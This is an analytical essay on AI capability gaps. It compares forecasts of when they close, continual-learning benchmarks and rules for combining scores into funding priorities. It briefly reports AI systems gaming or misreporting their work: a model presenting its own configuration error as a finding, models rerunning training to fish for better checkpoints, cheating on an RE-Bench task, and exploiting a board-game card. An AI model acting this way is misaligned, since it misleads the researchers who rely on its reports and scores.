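The status reports in such lists go out of date faster than the categories. In April 2026, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) described the leading models as well below expert level on FrontierMath. Five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the benchmark's top tier. Another entry in the same table, which said that people still directed research strategy and came up with the new hypotheses, has lasted better.

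AISI's projection for long tasks may also have been too slow. AISI used METR's long-run trend, in which the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every seven months, and projected that models would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2030. But *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) had already reported a doubling time of three and a half months since the start of 2024, though from few data points. At that rate, the wait from October 2025 would be half as long, and models would reach that level around the end of 2027.

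AI has made clear progress on at least one test of adaptability. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. But ten rounds of one game with fixed rules require much less adaptation than months in a job where the goals keep changing.

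The errors that limit reliability have changed in kind, and those that remain are mostly errors of judgment, as Mollick's trials suggested. When Hong and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the output limit too low for those models to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. Astra then presented the failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A benchmark for false statements would probably miss this mistake, because the 22% figure was accurate and only Astra's explanation of it was wrong.

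The same tests give the best evidence on hard-to-check work. The leading models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while the human designer's was clean and simple. In the November round, Hong found that Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% by Epoch's standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A funder who looked only at Epoch's index of benchmark results, on which the two roughly tied, would have missed this difference in practical work. On one kind of task, analyzing a data center, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

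An average of this kind can make progress look slower than it is. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. If testers retire each task once AI can do it, the remaining tasks will always show a gap, however much work AI has already taken over.

### Is original insight one gap or two?

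Most of AISI's interviewees agreed that AI's failure to produce original ideas of scientific value was a major shortcoming. In mathematics, that judgment held for only about a year. By late 2026, AI had proved several famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain hard problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that, according to Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, the proof's construction is completely new, which makes it an original insight by any ordinary standard.

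Yet in Epoch's research tasks a month later, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. The two results are easier to reconcile if original insight is two abilities rather than one, divided by whether somebody can check the output easily and reliably.

A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. A model that has one can try a strange idea, find out that it fails, and try another, thousands of times if necessary. It doesn't need to recognize promising ideas, as long as it generates enough variety. A model planning a research project has no such checker and has to judge its own drafts, which current models do badly. Hong found that they preferred their own output to better human work, and a model that overrates its first attempt is less likely to try again.

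An experiment from the same autumn complicates this division. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to invent a machine-learning technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which researchers had recently published and in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, neither of which had seen the SDPO paper, 3,000 hours of GPU time each (GPUs are the chips used to train AI). Each model had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and improve on the results. Success was measured numerically, so on a simple reading the task was verifiable.

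Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but it also slowed training. After adjusting for the slowdown and excluding improvements outside the rules, Owen and Bye credited it with 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

The quality of the check may be part of the explanation. A training run costs money, and its score depends partly on chance. Both models exploited this by repeating nearly identical runs, which Fable 5 did "purely to fish for better checkpoints", according to its notes. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even when the new technique does nothing. Submitting a false proof to a proof checker ten times, by contrast, doesn't make it more likely to pass. Asking how much each check costs and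 how often it gives the wrong answer is therefore more useful than sorting tasks into verifiable and unverifiable.

Carrying out ideas was a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and both showed signs of having memorized its details, but they still didn't match its results. The comparison with mathematics has another weakness, because a laboratory can use unreleased models and far more computing power on a famous conjecture than Epoch could afford for its test.

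The distinction still matters for a budget, because a single line for "original insight" would hide the choice between two kinds of spending. Where checks are expensive or noisy, a laboratory can invest in better ones, for example by requiring a set number of repeat runs and counting all of them. Where the result depends on judgment, it needs people to grade work, or models that assess their own work more accurately.

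### From gaps to months

Unlike AISI's list, an earlier forecast by Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch estimates the sizes of gaps, in months. It appeared in April 2025 as part of the research behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress speeds up dramatically.

Lifland and Jurkovic wanted to predict when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Under their definition, the company could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best of those engineers. The definition includes programming an experiment but not deciding which experiment to run.

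They used two methods. One extends METR's time horizon trend to the level a superhuman coder would need. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts from the saturation of RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks. A benchmark is saturated when scores are too high to distinguish between systems. Lifland gave the second method much more weight because it models each remaining gap explicitly.

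RE-Bench has seven tasks, but Lifland and Jurkovic used five. A model could do well on one of the others by luck, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on the last. The median human score was 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. The best AI result was about 0.6, from a setup that made several attempts and kept the best. They set saturation at 1.5, about what they thought the best human would average. To date it, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to past record scores,

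s(t) = U / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where s is the score at time t, k sets how steeply it rises, t₀ is the midpoint, and U is the ceiling. They didn't know the ceiling, so they drew it at random from a normal curve centered on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The curve reached 1.5 some time in 2026.

A model that saturates RE-Bench still works on small programs with clear goals and a running score. Seven gaps separate it from a superhuman coder. The table gives each forecaster's median estimate of each gap's size, in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. FutureSearch's figures combine the views of two professional forecasters.

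| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take a person about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Code files totaling more than 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague brief and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several bodies of code that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
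| Specialization | The exact projects of the leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| **Sum of medians** | | **42.5** | **32.6** | **74.6** |

The forecasters based the first estimate on the most data. Lifland expected a model that had just saturated RE-Bench to succeed 60% of the time on eight-hour tasks. Requiring 80% success would shorten the tasks to roughly two and a half hours, because METR had found that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the time horizon about fivefold. The midpoint of Lifland's range for the target was about 90 hours of work. Going from two and a half hours to 90 takes about five doublings. At three months per doubling, the midpoint of the range for the doubling time, that takes 15 months,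 compared with 18 in the full simulation.

Even this gap depends on a guess about the shape of the trend. Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the total for an endless series of doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

so the model would predict an infinite time horizon in under four years, whatever the starting point. The curve can only be an approximation over a short stretch. Lifland later let the 10% figure vary.

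Each milestone in the list includes all the earlier ones, which prevents double counting. The "parallel projects" gap is small because a system that can already manage month-long projects and huge bodies of code has most of the skills that milestone requires. But this also makes a gap's size depend on its place in the list. Lifland assumed that the first two milestones would solve 50% to 90% of the problem of missing feedback, and cut the estimate for that gap accordingly. If that gap had come first, the estimate would have been two to ten times as large. If a funder ranked research projects by these figures, the ranking would therefore depend partly on the order in which the forecasters listed the gaps.

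### Why the medians do not add up to a forecast

The bottom row of the table helps to compare the forecasters, but none of its figures is a forecaster's median for the whole distance. The median is the value that the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and adding the medians of lopsided distributions doesn't give the median of the total.

Suppose that closing a gap takes one, three or nine months, with equal probability. The median is three months. If the times for two such gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18 months. The median total is 10 months, more than the 6 months you get by adding the two medians. This is because one long delay is enough to make the total long, and two gaps give two chances of a long delay.

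Most of the forecast's gaps have this lopsided shape. Lifland and Jurkovic modeled them as lognormal distributions, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve. In such a distribution the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% range. Lifland's range for missing feedback runs from 0.8 to 45 months, so the median is

√(0.8 × 45) = 6 months

while the average, which the long tail pulls upward, is about 21 months.

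The median total also depends on whether the lengths of the gaps are correlated. If the two gaps in the small example always took the same time, the possible totals would be 2, 6 and 18, and the median would be 6 after all. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed a correlation of 0.7, since whatever makes one gap hard probably makes the others hard too. With that correlation, and with all seven gaps treated as lognormal, a rough calculation from Lifland's published ranges gives a median total a little above 50 months, compared with 42.5 for the simple sum.

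The total is still not a waiting time, because its unit is a month of progress at the 2024 pace. Lifland and Jurkovic expected AI to speed up AI research along the way, and let the pace rise exponentially as the gaps closed. If the pace goes from v₀ to v₁ over a total gap G, the time it takes is

T = G × (1/v₀ − 1/v₁) / ln(v₁/v₀)

Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast. Better algorithms counted for half of all progress and more computing power for the other half, so if computing power kept growing at its 2024 rate, the overall pace would rise to (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75 times the 2024 rate. With the pace rising to that level along the way, a gap of 42.5 months at the 2024 rate would take 21.5 months to close. If algorithms improved only three times as fast, which was also within Lifland's range, it would take about 31 months. The difference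 of more than nine months is larger than any gap in Lifland's column except the first.

After adding the date of saturation and some smaller adjustments, this method gave median years of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. The 80% ranges extended to 2044 for Jurkovic and past 2050 for Lifland and FutureSearch.

### The disagreement over missing feedback

The forecasters agreed most closely where they had measurements. FutureSearch's total is 42 months larger than Jurkovic's, even though its figure for the time horizon is the smallest of the three. Missing feedback accounts for 15.3 months of the difference and the catch-all category for another 11.7.

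Jurkovic started from RE-Bench scores, where letting a model make several attempts and keeping the best improved results as much as four to eight months of progress. This method works only when something scores the attempts. That advantage probably covered about a third of the gap, which would make the gap 12 to 24 months. Jurkovic then expected a system that could manage very long projects to have already closed half of it, leaving 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic's final median of 3 months is well below that range because training on easily checked tasks might carry over to other tasks, and this hope influences the estimate more than the data do.

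Jurkovic also compared METR's tidy tasks with its messier ones. On tasks under an hour, the best model's success rate on messy tasks was one that another model had exceeded on tidy tasks 15 months earlier. On longer tasks the lag was seven months, but the success rate was only about 10%.

Lifland began with a similar estimate for the loss of repeated attempts, raised it because many tasks are even harder to evaluate, and lowered it because long projects would already have taught the model to work with poor feedback. Lifland's instinct was that a model that could do hard projects with feedback would not find vaguer ones much harder. But Lifland also admitted to having been surprised before, when models improved quickly on easily checked benchmarks but had less real-world effect than people had expected from the scores.

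FutureSearch gave more weight to how AI agents had earned their scores. In one RE-Bench comparison, agents checked their score 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' success came from adjusting initial settings and watching the score. FutureSearch also expected real projects to require a model to keep track of the changing and often unstated wishes of dozens of people.

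Epoch's results from late 2026 favor the higher estimates but don't settle the matter. Nineteen months after the forecast, the best models were still noticeably weaker on open-ended work and misjudged the quality of their own output. But Jurkovic's three months begin only when the first two milestones are complete, so the passage of time alone can't refute that estimate. Still, Jurkovic would rank missing feedback in a three-way tie for third and FutureSearch would rank it first, so the two rankings would lead to different allocations of research money.

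### Missing gaps, and what moved the dates

Soon after publication, one critic objected that such forecasts have a poor record because people discover new gaps once the old ones close. Lifland replied that with earlier benchmarks it was usually clearer that solving them would leave AI nowhere near superhuman coding. But he accepted the warning, recalling that people had once thought chess would require general intelligence.

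The forecasters allow for this problem with an "other" category, which makes up 9% of Jurkovic's sum of medians, 13% of Lifland's and 20% of FutureSearch's. Funders can't buy training data for an unknown gap, even if forecasters can estimate its size. They can only pay for broad testing that might reveal what it is. The estimate is also hard to assess. FutureSearch's written reasons for its 14.7 months in this category repeat its reasons for the feedback gap word for word, so the total may partly count the same concern twice.

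The same critic noted that the list omitted the ability to come up with new ideas. Lifland replied that superhuman coding hardly required this ability, that AI already had it to some extent, and that it might not lag far behind other skills. The first claim is sound, because the definition of superhuman coding leaves the choice of experiments to people. The last claim looks weaker after Owen and Bye's experiment, in which models that could program and run a whole research project got at most 15% of the way to a published human result. A list of gaps for superhuman coding is therefore a poor guide to what AI would need in order to do research on its own.

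Lifland revised the forecast in May 2025 without adding or removing any gaps, and the median from the gap method moved from December 2028 to March 2030. A better model of diminishing returns to research effort added eight months, the largest single change. New assumptions about the growth of the research workforce added another four months.

In December 2025, Lifland and other forecasters from the *AI 2027* team published a new model that relies on METR's time horizon instead of a sum of named gaps. They attributed the shift in their forecast dates mainly to how they modeled the automation of research, not to dropping the list of gaps. A forecaster may well do better with one trend that METR measures regularly than with seven estimates, several of which are guesses. A laboratory deciding what to train next still needs the separate gaps, because it cannot work out from a longer time horizon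 whether to collect larger codebases or hire people to grade work done from vague instructions.

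## Sorting gaps by the kind of advance needed to close them

Estimating a gap in months doesn't show how to close it. An eighteen-month gap could take eighteen months of routine data collection, or it could stay open until somebody has a new idea. Some researchers therefore sort gaps by the kind of advance needed to close them. This scheme guides spending more directly than the others because each category implies a type of research to fund.

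### Three classes of advance

Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, built a scheme of this kind on the ten-category score from *A Definition of AGI*, which Adam Khoja had helped to write. They set aside the areas where models already matched educated adults and asked how large an advance each remaining gap would require. They used three classes:

- "business-as-usual" research and engineering, which improves models step by step with known methods;
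- a "standard breakthrough", on the scale of the first reasoning models, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which work through a problem at length before answering;
- a "paradigm shift", which reshapes the whole field, as the pretrained transformer did. The transformer is the neural network design from 2017 that underlies today's language models, and pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

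| Gap | Evidence in October 2025 | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Visual reasoning | On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9% | Business as usual |
| World modeling (an intuitive grasp of how physical things behave) | On IntPhys 2, which asks how plausible the events in a video are, the best models barely beat chance | Business as usual, with less confidence |
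| On-the-spot reasoning | Top models did 15 to 40 points better on visual IQ puzzles when they received them as text | Business as usual, through better vision |
| Hearing and speech | A startup, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the largest companies | Business as usual |
| Speed | Speed and cost at a fixed level of performance improved dramatically every year | Business as usual |
| Working memory for images | On MindCube, a test of spatial memory, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%, still below the human average | Business as usual |
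| Avoiding invented facts | On SimpleQA, GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of questions, and Claude models to far fewer | Business as usual |
| Lasting learning after release | GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero | Standard breakthrough |

No gap went into the paradigm-shift class.

In vision, the SPACE score rose 27 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5 (August 2025). At that pace, models would gain the remaining 18 points in ten more months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI reports that people score about 95% on a sample of MindCube questions, and the same calculation puts models at that level in the autumn of 2027. Two scores can't show whether progress follows a straight line, but neither projection depends on a new idea.

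For speech and invented facts, Khoja and Hiscott could point to a company that had already done better than OpenAI. That shows a method exists, but not that it will bring models to human level.

World modeling has neither kind of evidence. Khoja and Hiscott expected it to improve because general progress tends to raise many abilities at once, but noted that some researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, has argued that understanding the physical world may take more fundamental advances.

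### The case for a breakthrough in continual learning

Developers freeze a model's weights after training, so use doesn't change it permanently. For most other gaps, models already had part of the ability, and more training could improve it. For lasting learning, Khoja and Hiscott saw nothing to build on except long context windows, a workaround that *A Definition of AGI* had already criticized.

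They stopped short of predicting a paradigm shift because the leading companies were already investing heavily in the problem. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that several ideas close to existing methods might work, including updating a model's weights while it reads its context. That is weak evidence, since company leaders have an interest in sounding optimistic. A gap's class also depends on where one looks for the obstacle. A near-chance score on IntPhys 2 also gives researchers little to build on, so the same argument could have put world modeling among the gaps that need a breakthrough.

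Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Long-term memory storage makes up a tenth of the score, so a model that gets zero in that category can't score above 90% overall. The forecast therefore depends largely on when a breakthrough in long-term memory storage arrives. In a note added to a repost of Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja wrote that newer models had made him more confident in the same dates.

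### Odds instead of labels

*At the threshold*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025), gives probabilities instead of the single labels that Khoja and Hiscott use. Aguirre, a physicist, listed 15 capabilities in which the AI systems of mid-2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell short of human experts. For each one, Aguirre estimated how likely AI was to reach human level by scaling up current techniques, by adding other known techniques, or by developing new ones. The table below shows the estimates for nine of the 15 capabilities, in percent.

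| Capability | Scaling | Known techniques | New techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 95 | 5 | 5 |
| Planning | 10 | 85 | 5 |
| Avoiding invented facts | 30 | 65 | 5 |
| Flexible problem solving | 15 | 75 | 10 |
| Learning and memory | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| World models | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| Agency (acting to pursue goals) | 5 | 90 | 5 |
| Originality | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Sentience | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The reasoning row adds up to 105, presumably by mistake. Every other row adds up to 100, which leaves no chance that a gap never closes. The table also has no dates or costs.

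Khoja and Hiscott rank two of the gaps in the opposite order from Aguirre. They expected lasting learning to need a breakthrough and world modeling to need only routine work. Aguirre estimated a 15% chance that learning and memory would need new techniques, and a 30% chance that world models would.

Part of this disagreement is about words. Aguirre counted continual learning among the known techniques because methods for it existed, although nobody had yet built them into large general models. Khoja and Hiscott would call making such a method work at full scale a breakthrough. They also treat the first reasoning models as the standard example of a breakthrough. Aguirre revised the reasoning row after those models appeared, when further progress looked like scaling an existing method, and regarded the problem as essentially solved, giving scaling 95%.

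Aguirre concluded that scaling and known techniques had put the industry on course for broadly superhuman AI. Each row supports that view apart from sentience, which Aguirre doesn't consider necessary for powerful AI. But a system that needs all of the other 14 capabilities needs every one of them to go well. If the rows were independent, the chance that at least one would require new techniques would be

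1 − (0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.70) ≈ 86%

where each number in the brackets is the chance that one capability does not require them. Aguirre points out that the capabilities are not independent and tend to improve together. If they were as closely linked as possible, the figure would fall to 30%, the chance for world models alone. Aguirre allowed for surprises of this kind, but expected the companies to overcome them because they were spending several times what the Apollo program had cost.

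### What had closed by December 2026

Reasoning has advanced the most. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on ARC-AGI-3 fits both schemes, and part of that result came from ordinary engineering in the software around the model. Aguirre's high odds that known techniques will close the gaps in planning and agency also look sound. Kinniment and colleagues found rapid improvement in the abilities that matter for AI research, and today's agents are still mostly language models with tools and further training. Originality is harder to judge, because AI has found new proofs in mathematics, but Owen and Bye showed that it has done poorly at inventing training methods.

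Vision has improved unevenly. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports a comparison with 80 children in which most leading models scored below the average three-year-old on basic visual tasks. A preview of Gemini 3 Pro beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind typical six-year-olds. Newer models do better on other tests. GPT-5.5 scored 93.8% on the 80 spatial questions in Snap's *Measuring Spatial Intelligence in LLMs*, although one of the seven categories is coordinate and geometric math, which a model can solve by calculation. Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6% and GPT-6 Astra 71% on Chartography, a test of reading specialized professional charts that appears alongside Surge AI's *DAYJOB* benchmark.

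These results are compatible with Khoja and Hiscott's view that routine work would keep improving vision, but they don't show that it will close the visual gap. A funder who had relied on the SPACE trend would have expected that gap to be nearly gone by now.

None of this progress seems to have needed a paradigm shift. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, published by Transformer, notes that the transformer architecture has dominated AI for a decade. But the researchers it covers are backing alternatives such as world models, pure reinforcement learning and systems that combine neural networks with symbolic rules.

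### The state of continual learning

For a long time, researchers could not measure this gap well. In June 2026, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues wrote in *Continual Learning Bench* that no high-quality benchmark for continual learning existed. By November, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) could list five for language agents, three of them from that year.

Asawa and colleagues wanted to separate learning from general ability, because a strong model can score well without learning anything. In one of their six tasks, a model answers 40 questions about a database with confusing table names and inconsistent price formats. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and using fewer earns a higher score. A model that remembers the database's oddities should need fewer and fewer queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes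 wrong.

They ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every question, and calculated

gain = (r₁ − r₀) / (r_max − r₀)

where r₁ is the average score with experience, r₀ the average without it, and r_max the highest possible average. If a model scored 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it, its gain would be 15/60, or 25%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of the task in its context window and no special memory software, achieved 25.4%. The same model with a notepad achieved 18.2%. ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons, reached only 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. Models often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. These models all predate the summer of 2026, but continual learning was still a key challenge for AI agents in October, according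 to *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which tested eleven leading model variants in simulated work with people.

Epoch AI studied the same gap over several months with a board game, Earthborne Rangers. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve, even though they played up to 30 times and took notes. Much of the problem was "fatigue", which makes a player lose cards and ends the day early. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 took 2.1, and a player who moves at random takes 3.5. Written advice from an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 of the 21 possible objectives, so the models had trouble using lessons as well as finding them. A more detailed guide later helped more.

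Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page compares a model's best result after eight practice games with its best result without practice. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou has since found that the best models learn from practice almost as much as people do. Epoch had to distinguish between gains from practice and higher scores in general, because GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in over half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned.

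The models made these gains without any change to their weights. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark, found that a model could carry lessons forward only through its own notes and the summaries that replace older text when the context window fills. So whether Khoja and Hiscott chose the right class depends on how the gap is defined. If it is a failure to improve with experience, routine engineering has closed a good part of it, and they overestimated the advance needed. If it is a lack of lasting storage inside the model, notes are another workaround and the gap is still open.

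The evidence doesn't yet cover the time scale they had in mind. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours, so ten take about a week of work.

Some researchers are working on models that keep learning after training. NYU Center for Data Science's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a method, developed with LeCun and others, that lets a robot's model of its surroundings adapt when an object is lighter than expected or a familiar task moves to a new place. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a network learns new ones, "totally curable". If he is right, Aguirre's 80% for known techniques will look more accurate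 than the breakthrough label. But Sutton also thinks that language models represent only about a quarter of intelligence, so the solution may not be an upgrade to them.

### Difficulty and neglect

A gap can stay open because nobody knows how to close it or because nobody has tried very hard. Khoja and Hiscott put audio in the second group. Sound has historically been easier for models to learn than images, and Sesame AI's voice models were well ahead of those from much larger companies. They concluded that the large companies had other priorities, and that known methods, faster responses and better data, such as recordings with clearly labeled accents and emotional sounds, might close much of the gap. This is good evidence that the gap in conversation belongs in the second group, but it is less convincing for rhythm and musical judgment, where GPT-5 also lost points and Sesame's product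 provides little evidence.

In July, Epoch similarly thought that focused training could plausibly improve how well models played its board game, and that AI companies probably hadn't made this a priority. Models improved within months, but it isn't clear whether anyone had trained them for such games or they had become better in general.

Even continual learning may be partly neglected. A commenter on an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten suggested that the obstacle is now mainly economic. A company that trains a new model every couple of months gains little from one that learns on the job, and each customer would need a separate copy that had to start over after every upgrade. If so, a funder should pay for cheap ways to move what one copy has learned into the next model. Another commenter cited an argument that a model trained by imitation can't become a true continual learner at all,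 in which case the funder should pay for different designs.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. Good audio data would cost $2 million and have a 90% chance of closing the audio gap. Each new approach to lasting memory costs $1 million to try and has a 5% chance of working. Once the funder has paid for the audio data, spending the other $8 million on audio can add at most ten percentage points. If the funder spends it on eight memory projects whose chances are independent, the chance that at least one works is

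1 − 0.95⁸ ≈ 34%

Putting the $8 million into one approach would be better only if the extra money raised its chance of success from 5% to more than 34%. The two kinds of project also need different supervision. An audio team can promise a lower error rate by a set date, and a funder can reasonably cancel the work if the team misses it. Most of the memory projects will fail, so a funder who applied the same rule to them would soon cancel them all.

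Neglect also affects who should pay to close a gap. The large companies could probably fix audio whenever it became profitable, so a public grant might only save them the expense, and a forecaster can treat the gap as a minor delay. Lasting memory is difficult but far from neglected, and $8 million is tiny next to what the companies are spending. A public funder would do better to support approaches that the companies have passed over. A funder therefore needs to know both how hard a gap is and who is already working on it, but the three classes cover only difficulty.

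### Naming the class in advance

The main objection to sorting gaps by the kind of advance they need is that people often recognize the size of an advance only afterwards. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, five years before it led to ChatGPT. In continual learning, people can look at the same 2026 results and disagree about whether a breakthrough has happened, is coming, or was never needed.

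Experts don't agree on the classes either. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research, and 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Some optimistic forecasters could have given the same answer. Khoja and Hiscott expected scaling to need help from a breakthrough, and Aguirre gave known techniques better odds than scaling in most rows. The survey therefore doesn't show how many of those who doubted scaling alone expected a paradigm shift.

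Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* offers a reply on the question of dates: even if AGI needs a paradigm shift, the wait may be short. The argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted a years has a chance of

a / (a + t)

of lasting at least t more. The transformer was nine years old when the essay appeared. The rule therefore gives a 50% chance of an equally large advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, which is about as soon as many people who believe in language models expect AGI. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the 25% point comes after about five years. But the same formula also gives a 25% chance that the next transformer-sized advance takes more than 27 years. The essay expects the true wait to be shorter than the rule predicts, because the number of AI researchers has grown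 so fast.

Khoja's forecast of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028 looks possible but bold when the rule is applied to smaller advances. The first reasoning models were about a year old in October 2025, so the rule gives a 75% chance of another advance of that size by the end of 2028. To justify the forecast, that advance would need about a two-in-three chance of solving continual learning, and all the routine work would have to be finished by then as well.

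A funder can allocate money without knowing a gap's class in advance, by estimating the odds of each class and revising them as results come in. Aguirre's table suits this purpose better than a single label. For example, a funder might have started with an 80% chance that known techniques would close the gap in learning and memory. After the autumn's board game results, the funder could have raised that figure and moved some money from new designs to better note-taking, without deciding whether a breakthrough had occurred.

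The *Astral Codex Ten* essay also argues that companies will not risk new paradigms while scaling still works, and that if scaling stalls, they will spend a few months trying the proposals they "already have lying around". That plan depends on someone having funded work on those proposals before they seemed necessary.

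## How the rule for combining scores decides where effort should go

A funder who knows the cost of closing each gap and the likelihood of success still has to decide how much closing it would be worth. When the aim is a higher overall score, that depends on the rule for combining scores. Two laboratories can agree on every category, score and cost but choose different projects, because one takes a simple average and the other uses a formula that gives weaknesses more weight.

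### From a formula to a spending rule

The usual rules belong to one family, the generalized mean. For n categories with scores c₁ to cₙ, each between 0 and 1, the overall score is

A = ((1/n) × (c₁^p + c₂^p + … + cₙ^p))^(1/p)

where p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1 this is the arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/c₁, 1/c₂ and so on.

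As p falls further, A approaches the lowest score. Burnell and colleagues' framework requires a system to beat the human median in all ten faculties, which works like taking the minimum because a system with one weak faculty fails. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* uses a "soft" minimum, in which the weakest ability dominates but the others still count a little.

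If category i improves slightly, calculus gives the rise in A per point of improvement as

(1/n) × (cᵢ/A)^(p−1)

In the arithmetic case the exponent is zero, so a point is worth 1/n in any category. When p is below 1, a point is worth more in categories with lower scores. Dividing a point's worth by its cost gives the gain per dollar, and the spending rule is to fund the category where that gain is largest.

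Take a system that scores 0.9 in mathematics, 0.6 in vision and 0.1 in lasting memory.

| | Arithmetic (p = 1) | Geometric (p → 0) | Harmonic (p = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.533 | 0.378 | 0.235 |
| Value of a point in mathematics | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Value of a point in vision | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Value of a point in memory | 0.33 | 1.26 | 1.84 |
| Memory relative to mathematics | 1 time | 9 times | 81 times |

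If a point takes the same effort in mathematics and vision but 20 times as much in memory, the memory values must be divided by 20, which gives 0.017, 0.063 and 0.092. Under the arithmetic rule, mathematics and vision tie, and memory is the worst use of effort. Under the geometric rule, vision comes first and memory is still last. Memory comes first only under the harmonic rule, and it overtakes vision when p falls below about −0.67.

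These values hold for small improvements. As memory improves, each further point is worth less, and even under the harmonic rule the funder should turn to vision once memory reaches about 0.13. For a large project, it is safer to calculate the overall score before and after.

The rule also assumes that a point means the same thing in every category. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that putting a legal score and a quantitative score on the same zero-to-one scale doesn't make a rise of 0.05 an equal improvement in both. Strict rules make this problem worse because they depend on the ratios between scores. If the designers of the memory test added some easy questions, the same system might score 0.3 instead of 0.1. Under the harmonic rule, a point in memory would then be worth 9 times as much as a point in mathematics instead of 81 times, so it would no longer justify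 20 times the resources.

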